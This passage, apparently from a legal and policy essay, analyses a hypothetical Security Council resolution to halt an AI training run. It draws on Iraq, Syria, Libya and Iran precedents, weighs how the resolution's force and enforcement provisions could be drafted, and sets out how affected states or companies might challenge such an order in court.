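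Formal acceptance isn't legally necessary. Iraq accepted the Security Council's demands and North Korea didn't, but both were equally bound. In practice, though, inspectors need the state's acceptance, because they cannot count chips in a building if the guards won't let them in. Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention let Assad present disarmament as a sovereign choice. The parties to the training cap could offer the host state something similar by letting it join with full rights on the day it surrenders the chips. They would give up little, and a government worried about its prestige might value the offer.

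All five permanent members voted for resolution 687, and in 2013 Russia and the United States had settled the main points before the Council met. Members can vote unanimously and still disagree about enforcement. China voted for resolution 1718 but told the Council that it did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo and firmly opposed the use of force. Permanent members later vetoed resolutions on both Syria and North Korea. Argentina also voted for resolution 1718, but its delegate said it did not intend to legislate controls on dual-use material. Nearly every AI chip is a dual-use item, so governments with a semiconductor industry to protect would have more reason to make similar reservations.

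The embargo is the part of the Iraq precedent that fits a training run least well. Iraq depended on oil exports, which are easy to block because they leave by pipeline and tanker. A state that can fill a building with 10,000 advanced chips probably has more varied trade and more useful allies. A ban on chip sales would not stop a run already under way. Broader sanctions could be too slow, since Libya was under UN or American sanctions for well over a decade before it gave up a nuclear programme that had never produced a weapon. If the host state were the United States or China, a general embargo would not be feasible.

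For Iraq and Syria, there were also people who already knew how to inspect at least some of the weapons, whereas no international body inspects data centres. In Syria's case, the OPCW had sixteen years of experience by 2013 and permission to rehire retired inspectors on short contracts.

### A six-week start

The Council adopted resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. The first nuclear inspectors began work in Iraq in mid-May, about six weeks later. The first chemical inspection started on 9 June and the first biological one on 2 August, four months after the vote.

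A run of 29 days, like the hypothetical one, would have finished before any inspector reached Iraq. Developers seldom publish the length of their largest runs, but Meta released figures for Llama 3.1 405B, its biggest model of 2024. That run used 30.84 million chip-hours on up to 16,384 H100s, so it took at least 78 days. If it had started on the day of the vote, it could have finished around 20 June, just after the first chemical inspection ended.

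Syria shows that inspectors can move much faster. An OPCW team arrived in Damascus on 1 October 2013, four days after the vote, and by the end of the month Syria had made its declared production equipment unusable. If an inspectorate were on call and the government cooperated, inspectors could therefore carry out a mandate in time to stop a training run of several weeks. But Syria had invited the inspectors and had already handed over a list of its chemicals and sites. The four days also exclude the time the Council needs to agree on a text, which might be longer than the training run if the cluster belongs to the host state.

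### What disabling the chips cannot undo

AI chips are easier to find and confiscate than most of what UNSCOM looked for in Iraq. They have serial numbers, a handful of companies design and make the most advanced ones, and nobody can make them in a converted civilian plant. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. They would look for existing chips by combining sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. A government could truck chips away, as Iraq did with its calutrons, but 10,000 of them in standard servers weigh about 160 tonnes and need several megawatts of power to run. Unlike Scud missiles, chips with a licence lock or kill switch can also be disabled from another country.

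The trained model is much harder to control, because it is a file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Destroying every chip in the building has no effect on a copy that has already been taken elsewhere. If inspectors arrive halfway through training, the developer probably still has a checkpoint, a saved state from which training can resume on other machines. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a modest hidden or rented cluster may be enough.

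The IAEA faced an early form of this problem in Libya, where much of the sensitive information that suppliers had sold, including material on nuclear weapon design, was in electronic form. The agency warned that this made the information easier to use and spread. But a bomb design is harmless without enriched uranium, which is scarce and closely guarded, while an AI model needs only the kind of chips that cloud companies rent out by the hour.

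The Iraqi approach works even less well when a developer rents its compute. The IAEA listed thirteen countries whose companies or workshops had supplied Libya's centrifuge programme, and a developer could spread its work over data centres in as many countries without shipping any equipment. The developer's host state cannot surrender chips that belong to a cloud company abroad, and inspectors who visited the developer would find only office computers. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the draft only partly address this.

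The Council also cannot confiscate what engineers have learned. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict some AI research as well as chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed compute threshold to go out of date and suggest that experts revise it regularly. By contrast, UNSCOM's 150-kilometre limit on the range of Iraq's ballistic missiles did not go out of date between 1991 and 1998.

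Disabling the cluster after a model is finished would still reduce the number of copies the host state could run at once and delay a successor. Inspectors could not remove the danger altogether, even if the Council promised this in a resolution.

### Which Iraqi methods would work in a data centre

Import notification is probably the part of the Iraq precedent that carries over best. Under resolution 1051, it meant comparing exporters' reports with Iraq's. So few companies make chips that exporters' reports would be easier to collect than they were for machine tools or growth media. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry and a record of each chip's successive owners, which would help trace resales. The method fails where a state makes its own advanced chips, as China does, because there are no imports to report.

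Declarations are useful when inspectors can check them against somebody else's figures, as UNSCOM could with Iraq's imported Scuds. In Syria the OPCW had no such figures, and it has been unable since 2014 to confirm that the declaration was complete, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. A declaration of chips would be closer to the Scud case, although smuggling would leave gaps. A declaration of models would be closer to Syria's, or even harder to check. UNSCOM could at least dig up fragments of the missiles that Iraq had destroyed in secret, but a deleted file leaves no physical remains, and inspectors who confirmed that one copy was gone still wouldn't know whether others existed.

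The rule that equipment used in a banned programme must be destroyed, even if it has civilian uses, also transfers badly to AI compute. It made sense for machines that Iraq had bought or adapted for weapons. But a chip used in a forbidden run is identical to one that wasn't, so its history is a poor guide to its risk. Inspectors would learn more from how many chips the host state keeps and how it connects them.

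Monitoring, as used at Iraq's dual-use sites, looks promising for large data centres, which are entirely dual-use. With tags, cameras and a resident team, inspectors could check that the host state isn't training a large model while it keeps serving banks and hospitals. There is a strong case against monitoring, however. A camera can show that a missile test stand is in use, but racks of chips look much the same whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and the tamper-resistant devices that might replace such access still have to be developed. Someone who distrusts the host state could reasonably prefer to copy the destruction carried out in Iraq, since inspectors can count 10,000 chips, crush them and leave. After the inspectors left in 1998, Iraq returned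 to banned missile work but never rebuilt the destroyed Al-Hakam plant.

That argument is persuasive for a cluster built only for training, in a country that is unlikely to admit inspectors a second time, but few large clusters are so specialized. If the same machines also process hospital records and payments, most Council members would probably be much more willing to vote for monitoring them than for destroying them, even if they doubted that the monitors could see very much.

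## May states enforce a mandate when the Council has not clearly said so?

Council members may delete paragraph 9 of the draft resolution, which lets named states use force against the listed chips, during negotiations. If they do and the host state keeps training, governments that want a strike could still argue that the Council has implicitly authorized one, because it has found a threat to the peace and the host state is defying its orders. Several NATO governments made a similar argument in March 1999, when they bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The Council had made Chapter VII demands of Belgrade the previous autumn, but had promised only to consider further measures if Belgrade ignored them.

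Keeping paragraph 9 creates a different problem. If the host state surrenders its chips and satellite images show a new cluster three years later, the named states might claim that their old permission applies again. Lawyers call this argument revived authorization, and the United States and Britain used it to justify bombing Iraq in 1998 and invading it in 2003.

### The argument from Iraq

The reasoning has four steps:

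1. On 29 November 1990, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 678 (1990)*, the Council authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. They could do so to enforce the original demand for withdrawal "and all subsequent relevant resolutions", and to restore peace in the area.
2. In resolution 687, the Council made a ceasefire conditional on Iraq's accepting its terms, including disarmament. It reaffirmed resolution 678 and did not repeal it, so on this view it only suspended the permission to use force.
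3. In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end the agreement. If Iraq commits one, the ceasefire no longer protects it.
4. The states that held the permission in 1990 may then use force again, without another vote, to make Iraq comply.

The US Justice Department concluded on this basis that existing resolutions gave "continuing authority to use force against Iraq", counting resolution 687 among the "subsequent relevant resolutions". The third step is the most doubtful, since it applies a rule about agreements between states to a Council decision. It also leaves open who decides that a breach has occurred. Britain thought only the Council could decide this, while the United States thought any state could judge the facts for itself.

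The argument had some early success. In January 1993 the Council's president twice called Iraq's conduct a material breach, and American, British and French aircraft then struck targets in southern Iraq. The next day, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said that the raid had a mandate under resolution 678 and conformed to the Charter. His statement is the best evidence for the argument, although a Secretary-General cannot give a binding interpretation of a resolution.

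### Desert Fox

By 1998 the Council was openly divided. In March, after Kofi Annan reached an agreement with Iraq on the presidential sites, the Council warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it broke the terms. Russia, France and China denied that the warning gave anyone automatic authority to attack. In November, after Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM, the Council unanimously condemned a "flagrant violation" of resolution 687 but did not call it a "material breach".

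The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four nights from 16 December, in Operation Desert Fox. Britain told the Council that the November resolution had implicitly revived the authority in resolution 678. Russia and China condemned the attack, and the Council could take no position because its permanent members were on both sides. British ministers had received less confident advice in private. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the 2003 war, previous attorneys general had called the legality of such operations "no more than reasonably arguable".

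### Resolution 1441 and the invasion

On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441. It decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Any further breach would be reported to the Council "for assessment", and the Council would meet at once "to consider the situation". The Council also recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences", but it did not authorize "all necessary means".

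The American and British ambassadors told the meeting that the resolution contained no "automaticity", and France, Russia and China said the same in a joint statement. But the American ambassador added that, if the Council failed to act, nothing in the text would stop a state from enforcing earlier resolutions itself. Each side could therefore vote for the text while expecting a different result. Byers, an international lawyer, defends this kind of deliberate ambiguity, arguing that when a powerful state seems ready to break the rules on force, it can preserve those rules for the future.

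Officials in Washington and London now had to decide whether "consider" required the Council to vote again. On 7 March 2003 Britain's Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, sent Tony Blair secret advice on the question, which the Guardian later published as Goldsmith's *Full text* (2005). He wrote that the resolution "leaves the position unclear" and that the safest course was to obtain a second one, according to the extract in JURIST's *Iraq war legal advice* (2005). He accepted that there was a "reasonable case" for revival without a second resolution, but this was a low standard, and the Iraq Inquiry records his view that a court might well disagree.

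Goldsmith had visited Washington, where officials assured him that they had refused any wording that required a second decision. He found them sincere but noted that there was little independent evidence that the French had accepted this. He also warned that he knew of no other state that shared the American view on who may decide that a breach has occurred, and that any use of force had to aim at disarmament, not regime change.

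Six days later he decided that the "better view" was that the conditions for revival had been met, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the legal basis for military action*. That view still depended on strong evidence that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. His office asked Blair to confirm this, and Blair's office replied that he was certain. The inquiry could not establish the grounds for his certainty. Meanwhile the United States, Britain and Spain had failed to find enough votes for a second resolution and withdrawn their draft.

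Kirgis and O'Connell (2003), in *Armed Force in Iraq*, compare the letters that Britain and the United States sent to the Council on 20 March, the day the invasion began. Britain claimed a right to enforce the disarmament resolutions, and the United States argued that Iraq had removed the basis of the ceasefire. Neither claimed that the Council had explicitly authorized the invasion.

### What the resolutions support

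The fullest reply came before the invasion of Iraq. In *Bypassing the Security Council* (1999), Lobel and Ratner argued that states need explicit authorization to use force except in self-defence. They said lawyers should read an ambiguous authorization narrowly and treat it as expired once there is a permanent ceasefire, unless the Council expressly extends it. They reasoned that the Charter's drafters wanted force kept under collective control, and that a government could avoid that control by finding its own permission in an old resolution. Both later signed Burroughs, Weiss and colleagues' *The United Nations Charter and the Use of Force Against Iraq* (2002), a statement opposing an attack without a new mandate.

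The wording of the resolutions mostly supports those who say the Council had not authorized the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In resolution 686, the Council expressly kept the authority to use force alive while Iraq carried out immediate demands such as releasing prisoners. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms a month later, has no similar sentence. In it, the Council decided that it would itself take "such further steps as may be required". Resolution 678 was also addressed to states cooperating with Kuwait against an occupation that had ended twelve years before the invasion.

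Supporters of revival can fairly point out that France and Russia wanted resolution 1441 to clearly require a second decision and accepted weaker wording. Negotiators usually lose a point when they leave it out of the text. But the Americans also failed to get an authorization of force into the resolution. When a resolution neither authorizes force nor requires states to seek authorization, the Charter's general ban on force should decide the matter, since the state using force is the one that needs an exception. On that reading, the legal case for the 1993 raid was respectable, the case for Desert Fox was weak, and the case for the 2003 invasion was weaker still.

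The practical objection to so strict a rule is that if Iraq could break the terms and rely on a permanent member to block any response, the inspections would have no threat behind them. This objection is sound, and drafters of a compute mandate should take it seriously. But the governments that decided for themselves in 2003 that Iraq was in breach were wrong about its stockpiles, and intelligence agencies probably would not judge a secret training run any better.

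### Libya and the problem of a broad permission

In Libya the authorization was explicit, and the dispute was about how far it went. As Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council adopted resolution 1973 on 17 March 2011 by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. The resolution authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force.

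NATO aircraft stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but they kept bombing until October, when rebels killed Gaddafi. Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers to the rebels, and France also airdropped weapons to them. Western leaders argued that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi remained in power. That was plausible, but acting on it meant that a campaign permitted in order to protect people could end only when he fell.

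Russia has cited the episode ever since. It did so in October 2011, when it and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria that contained neither sanctions nor an authorization of force. Russia's ambassador raised it again in April 2026, telling the Council that trust in states hiding behind "noble pretexts and vague language" had reached its limit in 2011, according to the Russian Mission to the United Nations.

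One should discount this somewhat, because Russia had an ally and a naval base in Syria and had opposed the Kosovo and Iraq campaigns long before the Libyan one. The Council has also continued to authorize force since Libya. In 2025 Russia and China abstained while it authorized one force to fight gangs in Haiti and another to secure Gaza. But neither mandate allowed force against a member state without its government's consent, which a strike on the host state's data centre would require.

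The Council has also granted much narrower powers over Libya. Since June 2016 it has let states inspect ships off the Libyan coast when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the arms embargo. Security Council Report's *Libya Sanctions* (2024) describes the Council still considering a renewal eight years later. The permission covers only ships in that area suspected of an offence the Council defined beforehand, and states must return to the Council to renew it.

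### The attacks on Iran

The American strikes of 22 June 2025 on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan are the closest recent parallel to a strike on a data centre, because the target was a technical programme. The United States did not claim a Council mandate. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) reports the strikes under Article 51 as collective self-defence of Israel, which had been bombing Iran since 13 June. It gives their objective as destroying Iran's enrichment capacity and cites decades of Iranian attacks. The Council held emergency meetings but adopted no resolution on the strikes.

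The campaign that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 was much larger. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) again invokes self-defence, this time to protect American forces, shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, Israel and other partners. It describes the campaign as the latest stage of a continuing armed conflict. If that is right, the United States did not need to show that a new attack was imminent. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, written by someone who has helped draft such letters, dismisses the legal case in its title. The United States also claimed self-defence for later strikes. The Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University records one on 9 June, after Iran brought down an American helicopter, a much more conventional basis for self-defence.

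American lawyers had good reason not to use the revival argument. UN sanctions on Iran had returned in September 2025, though Russia and China dispute this, but the Council had imposed them under Article 41, so there was no authorization of force to revive. A compute resolution without paragraph 9 would not authorize force either, so a government determined to strike would more likely claim self-defence, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft treaty.

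The Council's response in 2026 dealt mainly with what Iran did next. On 11 March it adopted resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. Members condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan and called them a serious threat to international peace and security (Mishra 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks*). The text does not mention the United States or Israel (Jewish Virtual Library, *UN Security Council Resolution Condemning Iranian Attacks on Gulf States*). A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting received only four votes. None of this shows that the Council approved the American campaign, since the United States could have vetoed any condemnation.

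### How the Hormuz draft shrank

Ten days later Bahrain circulated a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and the negotiations over it are the best recent guide to what members fear in an authorization. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes how the text changed. The first version invoked Chapter VII and allowed "all necessary means" in and around the strait until the Council decided otherwise. Members objected to the kind of force allowed, the area covered and the lack of an end date. Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII, then limited the authorization to the strait and adjacent waters and proposed a time limit of at least six months. At France's suggestion, it changed the wording to "all defensive means necessary".

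Russia and China vetoed the final text on 7 April, even though it only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting merchant ships. Eleven members voted in favour, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. In the General Assembly nine days later, China said that the Council must not "grant a license to the use of force", and Russia complained of vague criteria that left room for interpretation, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026).

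Careful drafting could still help despite the two vetoes. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that the war was still going on and that, on the day of the vote, Donald Trump was threatening to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges. It also reports that France had opposed authorizing force, so the limits were partly a response to an American ally. Clear limits could win over members with similar doubts about a compute mandate, but they would do little to change the vote of a permanent member that wanted to protect the host state.

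### Rewriting paragraph 9

In its present form, the force paragraph of the draft resolution names the states and the chips but repeats the phrase that caused trouble over Libya. It also fails to say who decides that the host state has not surrendered its chips. A tighter version might read:

*9. Authorizes the States named in the annex, once the Secretary-General has reported in writing that the host state has refused to comply with paragraph 7, to disable the listed chips at the facility identified in the annex by cyber operations or, if these are impracticable or have failed, by air strikes limited to that facility; decides that this authorization does not extend to any other facility, to the occupation of territory or to the removal of the government; and decides that it shall expire after sixty days and that no later breach shall revive it.*

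Naming the actors prevents other states from joining in for their own reasons, as any willing state could in Libya after notifying the Secretary-General. The list should name governments that can do the job, preferably not only the host state's rivals. A vendor that can shut down the chips remotely needs an order from its own government under paragraph 5, so it does not belong on the list.

The annex should identify the facility by address and coordinates. If the host state then moved its chips to another building, the named states would have to ask the Council to amend the annex. A phrase such as "and any facility to which the chips are moved" would avoid that step, but it would also let the named states choose new targets based on their own intelligence. It would be better to let the Secretary-General add a building after inspectors or other independent evidence had confirmed the move.

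Limiting the means is easier here than it was in Libya, because inspectors or satellite images can usually confirm that a data centre has stopped working, whereas protecting civilians has no natural end. If the data centre also serves hospitals, the paragraph should require the states to give notice so that operators can move those services. The notice would also give the developer time to copy the model, which paragraph 2 forbids but cannot physically prevent.

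The most important choice is who decides whether a breach has occurred. If the Council must decide, a permanent member can veto the response. If the named states can decide, the mandate repeats the American position of 2003. Giving the decision to the Secretary-General avoids both problems, but puts heavy pressure on an official who depends on the permanent members. During the Bosnian war, NATO air strikes needed the approval of both a UN official and NATO, an arrangement known as the dual key. UN officials were so reluctant to agree that in July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica, a town under UN protection, after only a token air attack. To reduce that risk, the draft should have the Secretary-General decide a factual question with a deadline, namely whether inspectors have received the chips by the tenth day.

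An end date would have prevented most of the argument over Iraq. The Council used one in 1994, when it gave a French-led force in Rwanda two months, and France withdrew on time. Resolution 678 had no end date, and a state that holds an open-ended authorization can block its repeal if it has a veto. Sixty days is short for diplomacy but twice as long as the hypothetical run. Under the last clause, on revival, the named states would need a new resolution for the new cluster that appears three years later.

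If members remove the paragraph altogether, they should replace it with *Decides that nothing in this resolution authorizes the use of force.* An operative paragraph would be harder to argue around than the preamble line in resolution 1929. Some governments would refuse to vote for it, however, because the host state would then know that defiance will not, for now, lead to an attack in the Council's name.

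## What limits bind the Council, and who could challenge its order?

Suppose the Council adopts the draft resolution, the vendor halts the chips and inspectors take them away. The host state, the developer and the cloud company will all want a court to rule that the order was unlawful. They have legal arguments because the Charter limits the Council's power, but it is harder to find a court that will hear them. So far, judges have mostly ruled on what states did to carry out the Council's orders.

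### The Charter's limits and peremptory norms

Under Article 24(2) the Council must "act in accordance with the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations". The purposes in Article 1 are broad, and the first is to maintain international peace and security. An order to halt a training run serves that purpose if the Council honestly believes the run threatens the peace. Article 1 also mentions "the principles of justice and international law", but applies them to the peaceful settlement of disputes, not to collective measures. The host state would do better to argue that the Council acted in bad faith. Van den Herik (2024), in *The UN Security Council*, holds that good faith binds states acting together in the Council as well as alone. The argument would have some force if the resolution's sponsors had listed only clusters that compete with their own companies, although motives are hard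 to prove.

The Charter does not mention proportionality by name. Lawyers infer it from Article 42, which allows such military action "as may be necessary", and from the idea that an organ should use its powers only for their intended purpose. Removing the 10,000 chips used in the run would be easy to defend as proportionate, but closing every data centre in the country would not.

Peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, are rules that bind everyone, whatever a treaty says. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, applied them to international organizations in its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022). Under Conclusion 16, an organization's decision that would otherwise be binding creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm. The commentary mentions the Security Council, but the conclusion itself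 does not. According to van den Herik, all five permanent members objected even to that mention because they feared that states would use it as an excuse to ignore resolutions. She finds the fear reasonable but thinks it calls for a procedure for claiming that a resolution conflicts with a peremptory norm, since the principle that the Council must respect these norms has wide support. Governments have been lukewarm, and a 2023 draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's legal committee only took note of the conclusions and of states' comments on them.

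The Geneva Observer's *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns* reproduces the commission's list of eight examples, which includes the bans on aggression, genocide and torture, and the basic rules of humanitarian law. Switching off a computer violates none of them. The best-known attempt to use such a norm against the Council concerned genocide, a much graver matter. In 1993 Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia had appointed as a judge for its genocide case, suggested that the Council's arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia might be making UN members unwitting accomplices in genocide, because it left Bosnia too poorly armed to defend its people. The rest of the court did not take this up.

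Humanitarian law could make an air strike under paragraph 9 unlawful. A strike by one state on another starts an armed conflict, so the laws of war would apply to it. They allow attacks only on military objectives, meaning objects that effectively contribute to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. A cluster that trains a commercial model in a country at peace may not meet that test, and a Council finding that it threatens the peace would not make it a military objective. Supporters of a strike could reply that a Council mandate overrides ordinary treaty rules through Article 103, but the duty to spare civilian objects is surely among the basic rules that the commission calls peremptory. The case for a strike would be stronger if the developer also worked for the host state's army.

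### The host state at the International Court of Justice

Libya came closest to getting the UN's main court to review a resolution. In November 1991 American and British prosecutors charged two Libyans with blowing up Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and both governments demanded that Libya hand over the suspects. Libya replied that the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against aircraft, let it try them itself. On 3 March 1992 it sued both governments and asked the court for an urgent order to stop them from coercing it. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted resolution 748, which obliged Libya to comply with the American and British requests.

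On 14 April 1992, the International Court of Justice refused the requested order by eleven votes to five (*Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention*, 1992). On a preliminary view, the judges considered that the duty to carry out Council decisions covered resolution 748 and prevailed over the Montreal Convention, but they expressly left the resolution's definitive legal effect open. The American lawyer Thomas Franck reads the decision as implying that the court has a power of review, since the judges looked at the resolution before deferring to it. That may be right, but the decision is very short, and the judges could have deferred without claiming any such power.

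Libya did better in 1998, when the International Court of Justice rejected, by twelve votes to four, Britain's argument that the resolutions had made the case inadmissible. The court reasoned that Libya had sued before the Council adopted them (*Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention*, 1998). By ten votes to six, it also postponed to the final stage the question of whether the resolutions had left Libya's claims without any purpose. The court never answered that question, because the parties jointly dropped both cases in September 2003, after Libya had agreed to compensate the victims' families.

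A host state that expects a resolution should therefore sue before the vote. Nobody can sue the Council in this court, so the state would need a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over the states acting against it. It would also have little time, since Libya waited six weeks for a ruling on its urgent request and paragraph 7 of the draft gives the host state ten days to surrender its chips. Companies cannot bring cases in this court, so a cloud provider would have to persuade its home government to take up its claim. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, but the opinion would take longer and would not be binding. In 1962 the judges noted that the UN has no procedure for determining whether the acts of its organs are valid.

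Libya got more help from other governments than from the International Court of Justice. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying most of the sanctions from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. It argued, among other things, that the sanctions resolutions breached the UN Charter. That August the two governments agreed to a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands, though they were under other pressures too. A compute mandate that many governments thought unfair could meet the same resistance, and it could be harder to enforce because chips are easier to smuggle than aircraft.

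### A company in the European courts

Individuals and companies have had more success in Europe by challenging the local measures that carry out the Council's orders. In October 2001 a Council sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the European Union froze his funds. Nobody showed him any evidence. In 2005 a lower EU court held that it could review the freeze only against peremptory norms, because member states had to obey the Council.

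The EU's highest court overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. According to *The Court annuls the Council regulation* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2008), the judges reviewed only the EU regulation and did not question the resolution's standing in international law. They accepted that the authorities could freeze money without warning, since a warning would let the owner move it. But the authorities had to give reasons as soon as possible afterwards, and they had never done so. The court found breaches of Kadi's rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. It kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the defects.

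The European Commission then sent Kadi the sanctions committee's summary of reasons and left him on the list. He sued again and won in July 2013, nine months after the UN had delisted him. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013), the authority must prove its reasons if the listed person disputes them, but one sufficiently detailed and proven reason is enough to justify the listing. Judges may see secret evidence even if the listed person cannot. The court examined each reason and found none backed by evidence, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013).

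If the EU closed a developer's cloud accounts under paragraph 4, the developer could use this case law, at least where the annex named it. The EU would have to show, for example, that this developer was running the forbidden training, and could not rely on the Council's assertion alone. A government that had identified the developer through intercepted messages would have to show them to the judges or risk losing. The case note *European Commission Et Al. V. Kadi (E.C.J.)* (2017) argues that the judgment opened a major gap in the system of targeted sanctions. For a company, the gap is rather small. Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory, and even the three months' grace would outlast the hypothetical training run. Winning would reopen an account but would not restore a destroyed cluster. It would also leave EU governments in breach of a resolution that still bound them.

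Khalaf Al-Dulimi's case is closer to the permanent loss of chips, because the authorities wanted to confiscate his property, not just freeze it. According to the Council, Al-Dulimi had been head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. He also managed Montana Management, a Panamanian company with money in Geneva. In 2003 the Council ordered states to transfer the assets of senior members of the old regime to a development fund for Iraq, and in April 2004 its sanctions committee listed both him and the company. In 2006 Switzerland ordered that about 270 million Swiss francs be confiscated. The Swiss Federal Court checked only that he and the company were on the list and that they owned the money.

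On 21 June 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held by fifteen votes to two that this breached the right to a court (*Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland*, 2016). The judges did not regard access to a court as a peremptory norm, but they presumed that the Council had not meant to exclude judicial scrutiny, since it had not clearly said so. National courts therefore had to check that a listing was not arbitrary, and this did not really conflict with Switzerland's Charter duties. According to the full judgment, France and Britain had intervened to argue that Switzerland had no room for manoeuvre, and Britain warned that national hearings could reach different results from the UN's (*Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland*, 2016). That objection is fair, because a sanction is no longer uniform if each country's judges can reopen it.

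A foreign company that lost its chips to a European government could therefore demand at least a hearing on whether the Council had listed it arbitrarily. It might not receive compensation, since the court awarded Al-Dulimi none. The judgment binds only parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so it would help against a Dutch order to a Dutch supplier, but not if an American vendor halted the chips on the US government's instructions. The Council could try to prevent such challenges by explicitly barring national courts from hearing them. That would be a mistake, because European judges would then have to choose openly between human rights and the Charter.

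### Hospitals on the same machines

A data centre that trains AI may also handle patient records and payments. That work runs mostly on ordinary processors, so halting only the AI chips would spare much of it, but would stop a hospital's AI tools for reading scans. Cutting the building's power or network would stop everything.

The embargo on Iraq shows that broad measures can badly hurt civilians and that the harm is hard to measure. The Council exempted medicine from the start, but Iraq imported most of its food, and coalition bombing had wrecked the power stations that ran its water and sewage plants. The Council offered the oil-for-food programme in 1995, but the first food under it did not arrive until March 1997. Two UN humanitarian coordinators in Baghdad later resigned in protest at the sanctions.

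In 1999 UNICEF reported that deaths of Iraqi children under five had more than doubled, based on a survey carried out with the Iraqi government in the areas it controlled. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the improvement of the 1980s had continued. Opponents of the embargo cited the figure for years. Several surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 results. Ordinary Iraqis did become much poorer under the embargo, but its best-known statistic is unreliable. A host state would have the same motive to exaggerate how many patients depend on its cluster, so inspectors would need their own figures.

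The Council has since become more careful about aid. In resolution 2664, adopted on 9 December 2022 by fourteen votes to none with India abstaining, it exempted humanitarian assistance and other support for basic human needs from the asset freezes in all its sanctions regimes. The exemption covers the UN, aid groups and similar bodies, and would let a relief agency pay a sanctioned cloud company. But because a chip shutdown is not an asset freeze, a hospital that lost its computing could not rely on the exemption, and a compute resolution would need its own.

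### Who answers for a mistake

If the vendor halts the wrong cluster and patients die, either the UN or the acting state might be responsible. In March 2000 an unexploded cluster bomblet from NATO's air campaign in Kosovo killed twelve-year-old Gadaf Behrami and blinded his younger brother. French troops controlled the area as part of KFOR, the NATO-led force that the Council had authorized, and the family argued that France should have marked or cleared the bomblets. In Behrami (2007) the European Court of Human Rights declared the case inadmissible. It attributed KFOR's actions to the UN because the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control", and it attributed mine clearance to the UN's own mission in Kosovo. The family had nobody to sue, because the UN is not a party to the European Convention and has immunity in national courts.

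Four years later the same court reached a different result in Al-Jedda (2011), a case from Iraq. British troops had held Hilal Al-Jedda in Basra for more than three years without charge. Britain argued that the UN was responsible for his detention, since the Council had authorized the multinational force, and that a Council resolution overrode his right to liberty. The court rejected both arguments and awarded him €25,000. It found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops, and that the resolution's language was not clear enough to require detention without trial.

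States that carried out paragraph 9 would be responsible for their actions, as Britain was, because they would choose the weapon and command the pilots. A government that ordered a vendor to halt chips would likewise be responsible for its order, as Switzerland was for the confiscation. Inspectors appointed by the Secretary-General would be UN agents, so UN immunity would cover their mistakes. Even when a state is responsible, its victims may have no remedy. In 2001 the court refused to hear a case brought by relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a Belgrade television station, because the victims had not been within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. It would probably also refuse to hear people hurt in a strike on a data centre. The law is unsettled on whether a remote shutdown brings its victims within a state's jurisdiction.

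### Changes to the draft resolution

These cases suggest one revision and three additions to the draft:

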